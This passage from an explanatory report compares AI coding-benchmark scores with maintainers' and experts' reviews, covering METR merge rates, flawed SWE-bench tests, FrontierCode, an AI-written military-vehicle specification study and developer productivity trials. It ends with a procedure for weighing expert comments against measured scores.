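The 24-point gap combines all three, so it does not measure how often agents damage the surrounding system. METR did not show that half of all working patches break something else.

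Damage to other code is still the most relevant category here, because every patch in the main analysis had already passed the regression tests. Those tests cover only some of a project's features, and the maintainers also considered effects outside that coverage. But the maintainers were reading the code and couldn't run the usual checks, so some of the damage they predicted might not have occurred. Recording only one main reason per patch could also hide damage in patches that failed to fix the original fault.

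The reasons changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more failures of core functionality among its passing patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

METR also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time:

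| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks above Claude Opus 4 on the tests but below it on the maintainers' decisions. The exact times are unreliable because the tasks vary little in length and METR had to extrapolate. The large drop between the two time columns is better supported than the ranking of the models. METR found only weak evidence that merge rates are also improving more slowly than test scores, and the difference largely disappeared when METR left out GPT-5.

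### First attempts and finished work

Each agent submitted one patch and had no chance to revise it. Human contributors usually get comments from a maintainer and try again, and the 47 human patches were the versions that projects had accepted. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. A short comment might fix a name that breaks the project's conventions. Damage to another feature is harder to fix this way, because somebody has to notice it before they can ask for a revision.

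An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, covered 18 tasks from two projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff then read 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged none of them ready to merge. They estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests, three had poor documentation and one had a fault in its core functionality.

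This study was much weaker than its successor. The reviewers were not maintainers, knew that the work came from AI and did not review human patches for comparison. Even if nearly half of all passing patches were ready to merge, a sample of four could contain none by chance. The five categories of fault also did not include damage to other code, so the study mostly shows that the agent left work unfinished.

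### Tests that reject correct work

Automatic tests can also be too strict. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because some of its tests reject correct patches. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). OpenAI chose tasks that a model had trouble with, so this percentage can't be applied to the whole set of 500. If every other task were sound, the flawed tasks would make up about 16% of the set.

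In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. One task was to make a diagram tool read type information in Python code. Its tests loaded a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a working patch that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

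OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. A model can therefore meet a requirement missing from the question by remembering the published answer, without working out anything about the project.

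These faults could affect METR's result, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. Maintainers checked 31 such patches, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. This is reassuring, but the sample was small and not random. Correcting for the error hardly changed METR's results, and the error does not affect how many of the passing patches maintainers rejected.

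OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, while a review by AI agents under human supervision found 200. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that specified one space when the hidden test required two.

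Broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of these had tests that accepted incomplete work.

### Reviews of newer models

Every model in METR's study now has a successor, but the forum post *Are LLMs not getting better?* noted that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for models after Claude Sonnet 4.5. The closest evidence on newer models comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers turned their standards into marking criteria for 150 tasks. Separately from style, the criteria cover whether a patch breaks existing code and whether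 it changes only what it needs to.

Some criteria are "blockers": a patch that fails any of them scores zero, because a maintainer would not merge it. A patch that passes them all gets a weighted score that also counts less serious matters, such as readability.

A matter of style can affect the wider system. In one task, the agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the error output. The program prints the same text as it would if every line went through the function, so a test of its current output would not catch the problem. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there.

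In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These figures imply a score of about 87% on the easiest 50, so the 13.4% says as much about the choice of tasks as about the model. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria in October. The table compares some of its scores with the same models' results on the previous version:

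| Model (October 2026) | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points, so a score of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of patches cleared them all. Maintainers would not necessarily reject the other 54.5%. The figures are not comparable with METR's merge rates, because programs and model judges apply the criteria and no maintainer reviews each patch blind. Cognition says that models struggle with unstated constraints and the long-term consequences of their changes. That may be true, but the total score doesn't show how many points a model lost for those reasons, and Cognition sells a product meant to deal with such problems.

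Maintainers' accounts from late 2026 are mixed. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, reports that AI fixes have gone from wrong or superficial to roughly right over the past year. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, still sees a lot of "correct" code that treats a symptom or solves the wrong problem. Lamb's project receives many patches that people seem to have generated from short prompts and hardly read, so these problems may reflect careless use as much as the models' limits.

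### Convincing documents about a military vehicle

Systems engineers coordinate the design of complicated products such as aircraft, starting with documents that set out what the product is for. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude could write such documents. They used teaching materials about Bulldog, a fictional unmanned ground vehicle that finds mines and attacks targets. A team of experts had written these materials, which included a statement of the vehicle's capabilities, a performance specification and an engineering plan.

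Topcu and colleagues divided the originals into about 52 short passages and prompted each model to write its own version of every passage. They compared the results with the originals using MAUVE, an algorithm that scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1.

| Prompts | Claude | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With more detail about content | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
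| With the same detail and a length limit | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

Measured by MAUVE, the final versions were almost indistinguishable from the experts' work, but nearly all of the improvement came from telling the models how long each passage should be. MAUVE was evidently responding to the form of the text, so a high score is little evidence that the engineering is sound. The sample was also barely above the algorithm's minimum of 50 passages.

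Two people then closely read the highest-scoring set, Claude's, and a third combined their findings into three types of failure:

| Failure | Subject of the passage | Experts' version | Claude's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining requirements too early | Environment | Comply with US environmental rules and treaties | Operate from −20 to +60 °C and in sandstorms, rain, snow and fog |
| Unsupported estimates | Cost of one vehicle | $0.60 million | $383 million |
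| Specifying too much | Protection of forces | Detect mines with a probability above 0.95 | Protect people, infrastructure and information from attack, accidents, disasters and disease |

Requirements set too early can rule out good designs before anyone has compared them. They can also lead to omissions, since engineers may assume a list of weather conditions is complete. No test could show whether the vehicle meets the demand to protect everyone from everything.

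Claude's cost estimate for one vehicle was more than 600 times the experts' figure and higher than the price of an F-35 fighter jet. Yet it put the cost of buying and running the whole fleet at $25 million, less than a tenth of its estimate for one vehicle. Both answers read like an expert's, with budget years and separate minimum and target values, but they could not both be true. Topcu and colleagues ran every prompt separately, so Claude had no access to its earlier answer. An engineer who combined the answers into one document would still have had to notice the contradiction.

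The clearest failure to consider the wider system involved a partner aircraft. The prompt explained that Bulldog must mark a target with a laser while communicating with an AC-130 gunship, which then attacks. In the passage about working with other forces, the experts allowed less than ten seconds to establish that communication. Claude instead specified ranges of 10 and 50 kilometres for sharing data between unmanned vehicles and did not mention the gunship. Because the prompt had described the gunship's role, a lack of specialist knowledge does not fully explain the omission.

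Other differences are harder to attribute to the model. "Environmental" can reasonably mean weather, as Topcu and colleagues partly concede. They also instructed the models to be verbose and to avoid phrases such as "as an AI language model", which may have discouraged warnings that an estimate had no basis. No prompt contained enough information to calculate the vehicle's cost, and a good answer would have included that caveat.

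Unlike METR's maintainers, the readers knew they were looking at AI output. They also had no second set of human documents for comparison, so the study can't show how many faults they would have found in another expert team's work. It is good evidence that documents with a high similarity score can still contain serious errors, but weak evidence of how often such errors occur. All three models are long out of date, and the readers examined only Claude's documents closely.

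### What the scores could not include

SWE-bench Verified's regression tests cover part of the surrounding system, but maintainers still found damage that the tests had missed. MAUVE doesn't check the surrounding system at all, so a document with a $383 million vehicle could score 0.99.

An expert's lower mark is not necessarily the better one, since maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches and OpenAI's engineers found tests that failed correct work. But a score that leaves out the surrounding system can't measure how well a model accounts for it. Adding the missing checks helps only if their results are reported separately. In a single total like FrontierCode's, a patch that breaks another feature and one that merely exceeds a size limit can both score zero, although only the first has harmed the project.

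## How to weigh an expert's comment against a measured score

An expert who writes that a model "misses the bigger picture" may be claiming that a failure happened, that it happens often, that it has a particular cause, that newer models won't fix it, or that the published scores leave out what matters. Each claim needs its own evidence, and an expert can easily be right about one and wrong about another.

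| What the comment asserts | Evidence that bears on it | What one example contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The failure exists | A full record, with the model version and date | Proof, if the record is genuine |
| It is common | A count of failures among attempts chosen in advance | Very little |
| It has a particular cause | A comparison in which only the suspected cause changes | An idea of what to vary |
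| It will last | Results from successive models on similar unpublished tasks | Nothing |
| The score measures the wrong thing | Blind review of work that passed, and an audit of the answer key | A requirement that the key may lack |

### Why a posted failure says little about frequency

If a model gets a question wrong 1% of the time and 10,000 people try it, about 100 of them will see a failure, and any of them can post it. Even if the model fails only once in 10,000 attempts on average, there is a 63% chance that at least one person will see a failure.

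People probably also post failures more readily than successes. If the failure rate is *p*, and people post a share *a* of the failures they see and a share *b* of the successes, then the share of posts that show a failure is

*pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

If people post 50% of a model's failures (*a*) and 0.1% of its successes (*b*), failures make up 83% of the posts about a model that fails 1% of the time, and 99% of the posts about one that fails 20% of the time. Someone who saw only the posts could hardly tell the two models apart.

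A posted failure can still be a common one. Kévin's car wash post showed four assistants failing, and Wunderlich found that only 20% of 530 runs were correct. The number of questions the expert tried before finding the failure also matters. If the expert picks a question in advance, asks it once and gets a wrong answer, a failure rate of 1% is unlikely, because the model would then fail only one time in 100.

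Test designers select failures too. Wu and colleagues had a strong reasoning model attempt each draft of their impossible requests. When it noticed the problem in a natural-sounding draft, another model rewrote the draft to hide the problem better. Like a screenshot, the best model's score of 54.8% therefore doesn't measure ordinary reliability.

### Kupers on patches and design

Roland Kupers, who advocates treating problems as complex systems, used ChatGPT to update a ten-year-old website. Kupers (2026) reports in *Limitations of AI*, a post of 8 April, that the early changes steadily improved the site, but later ones caused more and more side effects on other pages, until "a stack of band-aids had led to a mess". Kupers worked out a proper data structure with pencil and paper, then carried out a nine-point plan with ChatGPT's help. After that, Kupers told ChatGPT with every request to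 keep its changes consistent with the overall design. It repeated the instruction but kept suggesting patches.

The post is credible first-hand evidence that the failure happened, although it includes no code and doesn't name the version of ChatGPT. It is much weaker evidence for the general claim that AIs tend to work incrementally, because it covers one user, one site and one product. The bad patches also weren't independent, because once a site's code is a mess, the next change is more likely to break something, whoever makes it.

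Kupers hints with the heading "An incrementalist brain?" that the cause lies inside the model, but other causes could also explain what happened. The model may never have had all the site's files in its context, or it may have lost track of the design during the long conversation. ChatGPT also helped with the reorganisation once Kupers had planned it, so it may be able to work from an overall design without proposing one unprompted. Kupers adds that every physicist familiar with neural networks makes the same criticism, but offers no evidence.

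### A paired test of Kupers's comment

A tester could check the comment with pairs of website tasks that are identical except for one line in the site's design notes. Suppose six pages take their date format from one shared function, and the user asks the model to change the format on the events page. In the constraint-present version, the notes say that all pages must show dates in the same way, so the model should change the shared function. In the constraint-absent version, the notes say that each page sets its own format, so the model should change only the events page.

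A program can then load all six pages and record which ones changed. To detect whether the model patched the pages one by one, the program can alter the shared function and check whether all six change. Selectivity is the rate at which the model changes the shared function in one version minus the rate in the other.

Kupers also complained that the damage accumulated and that the model ignored a reminder, so the test needs some controls:

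| Control | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| Ten requests in a row on one site, and the same ten on fresh copies | Accumulated damage from difficult requests |
| The tenth request in a new conversation, with the code as the first nine left it | Messy code from a long conversation |
| A reminder about the overall design, and an irrelevant one of equal length | The content of the reminder from the extra words |
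| Web developers doing the same tasks | The model's faults from the difficulty of the work |

The results would support Kupers if the model usually patched only the events page in both versions, even with the reminder, and if side effects built up faster than they did for the developers. If the model changed the shared function in both versions, it would have the opposite fault to the one Kupers described. If the problem disappeared in a new conversation, the likely cause would be the length of the earlier conversation.

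The tester should decide beforehand what would count against the comment. For example, the comment would be wrong about the tested model if the results ruled out a selectivity more than 15 points below the developers' and the model's side effects grew no faster than theirs. About 100 pairs should be enough if the model and the developers both do about as well as the human raters did on CORE-100, because the margin of error on the difference would then be roughly ten points.

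### Hay on small models and reasoning

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* quotes Chris Hay, an IBM Distinguished Scientist, on why models recommend walking. Hay said that the ones that fail are typically "the smaller models or the ones with 'thinking' switched off". He added that a model is more likely to get the answer if it can spend more tokens on the problem. Wunderlich's results from February 2026 allow a rough check of the first statement:

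| Models compared | Correct runs out of ten | Does it fit Hay's account? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4-1 with and without reasoning | 8 and 0 | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2 Instruct | 2 and 0 | Too close to tell |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Pro | 0 and 4 | No |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 7 and 0 | Yes, for size |
| GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B | 1 and 1 | No sign of an effect of size |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 4 and 10 | No, for size |

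The Grok result is strong evidence that reasoning can help, since a difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0007). The Sonar comparison is weaker evidence against Hay's comment than it looks, because Sonar Pro's correct answers relied on a calculation about pollution. Wunderlich also used each provider's default settings, so some models that scored zero may have done little or no reasoning.

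Other studies fit Hay's account less well. Li and colleagues found that the preference for walking did not fall steadily with model size among the open-weight models they tested. DeepSeek R1, which always reasons, answered only 57.8% of the presence questions in their older benchmark correctly. Wu and colleagues also found frequent failures in large, recent models, but their set is an unfair test of Hay's claim because they chose questions that a strong reasoning model had answered incorrectly.

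The evidence on token counts is poor because several of the token budgets in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* were the same setting. Hay also leaves out the instructions that surround a question, which had a large effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*. Hay is right that reasoning can matter a lot, but model size is an unreliable guide. A fair test would put paired questions to one model family in several sizes, with reasoning on and off.

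Marina Danilevsky, another IBM researcher, says in the same article that the car wash question no longer works because it is on Reddit and models have learned it. She also explains that a model learns nothing new until its maker trains it again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still usually failed the question in March 2026 when given Jo's long instructions, but her claim is more plausible for models trained since then.

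### Trevelyan on verifiable data

James Trevelyan, an engineer who studies how engineers work, argues in *AI and its Limitations in 2026* (10 August 2026) that models became good at programming for two reasons. Programmers had published huge amounts of working code, and a computer can check new code by running it, so developers can generate more training data automatically.

Trevelyan says mechanical engineering has neither advantage. Most engineers work under confidentiality agreements. Designs seldom match what gets built, because workers adjust parts on the factory floor and often leave no record. Nobody can build and test millions of variations at almost no cost. Law has a similar problem, since a weakness in a contract may take years to discover. Trevelyan therefore expects little rapid progress beyond parts of software production.

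The explanation is plausible. METR also suggested in August 2025 that training on automatically checked results would favour tasks that a program can score. But it left open whether model judges could supply a useful training signal for other work, and the forecast depends heavily on the answer. Engineers can also simulate some designs cheaply, even if a simulation leaves out what happens on the factory floor.

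Trevelyan's own experience with translation complicates the argument. He finds machine translation mostly excellent, even though a program can't check a translation by running it, as it can with code. He attributes this to the European Union publishing its documents in many languages. Plentiful examples may therefore be enough without easy testing, and engineering firms might remove part of the obstacle by training models on their private records.

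Trevelyan's forecast about AI deserves less weight than his account of engineering practice. He knows first-hand how engineers document their work, but has no comparable record of predicting AI, and he admits he confidently expected self-driving cars by 2017. A direct test would give successive models two sets of engineering tasks of similar difficulty, one that a simulator can check and one that requires building the design. Engineers would mark both sets without knowing which model did the work. If the models improved equally fast on both, that would count against Trevelyan's explanation.

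### What experts see that a key leaves out

Someone who wrote an engineering test from design drawings alone might not know about changes made on the factory floor. An engineer who has worked there would know, and could ask whether the model's design allows for those changes. Experts often notice requirements that a test leaves out. For example, maintainers rejected many patches that had passed every test, and readers found a $383 million vehicle in a document with a near-perfect similarity score.

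Adding more tests of the same kind may not help. METR's staff found formatting or related faults in 75% of the patches that passed the tests and 73% of those that failed. Poor documentation was also common in both groups. Only four patches in the comparison passed, so these percentages are very rough, but they suggest that passing the tests is a poor guide to whether a patch has these other faults.

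Even when an expert who knows the work well finds such a fault, it takes a count to show how common the fault is.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR's trial in early 2025 showed how far experts can misjudge a rate in their own work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers proposed 246 real tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. The researchers then estimated

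change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI than without it. They had expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off. Economists forecast a saving of 39%, and machine-learning specialists forecast 38%.

The slowdown itself applies to a narrow setting: experienced people working on large, mature projects, mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Google engineers were faster with AI on a single complex task. METR's own later results also point towards a gain:

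| Trial | AI tools from | Developers | Change in time with AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Summer 2024 | 96 | About −21% (wide interval) |
| METR, first trial | February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| METR, returning developers | August 2025 onwards | 10 | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| METR, new developers | August 2025 onwards | 47 | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

Selection distorted the later trial. METR's February update (2026) reports that some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and that 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would probably have helped most, and METR considers the measured gain a likely underestimate. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than it did in early 2025. So the 19% slowdown is weak evidence against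 a developer's report of a gain in 2026.

METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers". The later results support that judgment. Even so, the only study METR knows of that compared estimates with timed work for the same people and the same measure is its own trial of 16 developers.

Experts may also judge differences between tasks better than they judge the overall effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the later data and found a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% for the whole sample. The developers' forecasts apparently contained some information about where AI would help.

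The wording of a question also affects the estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median answers were that AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Both can be true if people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample is also far from random.

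### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists have studied a similar conflict for about a century. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared clinical judgement, in which a professional weighs the facts of a case informally, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines them. The predictions included whether a prisoner would break parole and whether a patient would respond to treatment.

The formulas usually did at least as well as the professionals. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) found that 64 of 136 studies favoured the formula, 64 showed about equal accuracy and only eight favoured the professionals. They counted a difference only if it was about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies, the professionals had more information than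 the formula, and their experience made little or no difference to their relative accuracy. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

The way researchers score predictions partly explains the result. Suppose a share *q* of cases with the same recorded facts end in failure, and a forecaster gives each a probability *p* of failing. The average squared error is

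*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, therefore calls the contest "a rigged game". When judges score forecasts by their average and everybody has the same facts, the best possible forecast is the past rate, as long as the future resembles the past.

An expert can beat a formula by knowing a fact that the formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg, so a sensible observer ignores the 90%. Meehl accepted this but asked for a count of how often experts are right when they make such exceptions. Someone who rejects a model's score because "this project is different" should keep the same kind of count.

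This research doesn't show that a benchmark should overrule an expert. The researchers checked the formulas' predictions against actual outcomes, such as whether a prisoner broke parole. A benchmark score is a success rate on other questions, and usually nobody has checked how well it predicts success in a particular company. Meehl also limited his claim to questions with a few possible outcomes, and considered expertise indispensable for open-ended ones. Statistical methods suit a question like how many of next month's patches will have to be undone, but an expert needs to decide what a good patch should do before anyone can start counting.

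### A procedure for weighing the two

1. Write down which claim the comment makes and what result would count against it.
2. Record the date, the exact model version, the reasoning setting, the tools and all the instructions. If the model has changed since, repeat the test before relying on either the comment or the score.
3. Draw a sample of tasks from real use before seeing any answers, and count the successes as well as the failures. Where the claim concerns a constraint, include versions without it.
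4. Mix the model's work with human work and hide who produced each piece. Reviewers should not see the automatic score either.
5. Have at least three people review each piece independently, and report how often they agree beyond chance. Cohen's kappa does this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most there could be. In Li and colleagues' check of their model judge, 89.7% agreement gave a kappa of 0.79, because chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time.
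6. Give qualified people the same tasks, information and number of attempts as the model. Without this comparison, reviewers may blame the model for faults that they would also find in human work.
7. Audit a random sample of the answer key, including items that the model passed. An audit of failures alone will find tests that are too strict but miss tests that are too lenient.

If the score and the experts still disagree, someone should go through the individual cases on which they differ.

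| What the cases show | What to do |
|---|---|
| The key is wrong | Correct it and score every model again |
| The key omits a real requirement | Score that requirement separately, on new tasks |
| The reviewers disagree with one another | Report the range of their verdicts |
| The two sides predict different failure rates in use | Follow real outcomes and count them |

The last kind of disagreement can take months to settle, and a company may have to decide sooner. Grove and Meehl point out that using both methods doesn't help when they lead to opposite actions. Comparing the cost of each error can help the company decide. Suppose a human check of a website change costs $50 and catches any fault, and an uncaught fault costs $1,000. Checking is worthwhile if more than 5% of changes are faulty. If the estimate is 2% from the benchmark and 20% from the experts, the disagreement affects the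 decision, and checking is the safer choice for now. If a check costs only $5, it is worthwhile on either estimate. At either price, checking the first few hundred changes would also show which estimate was closer.
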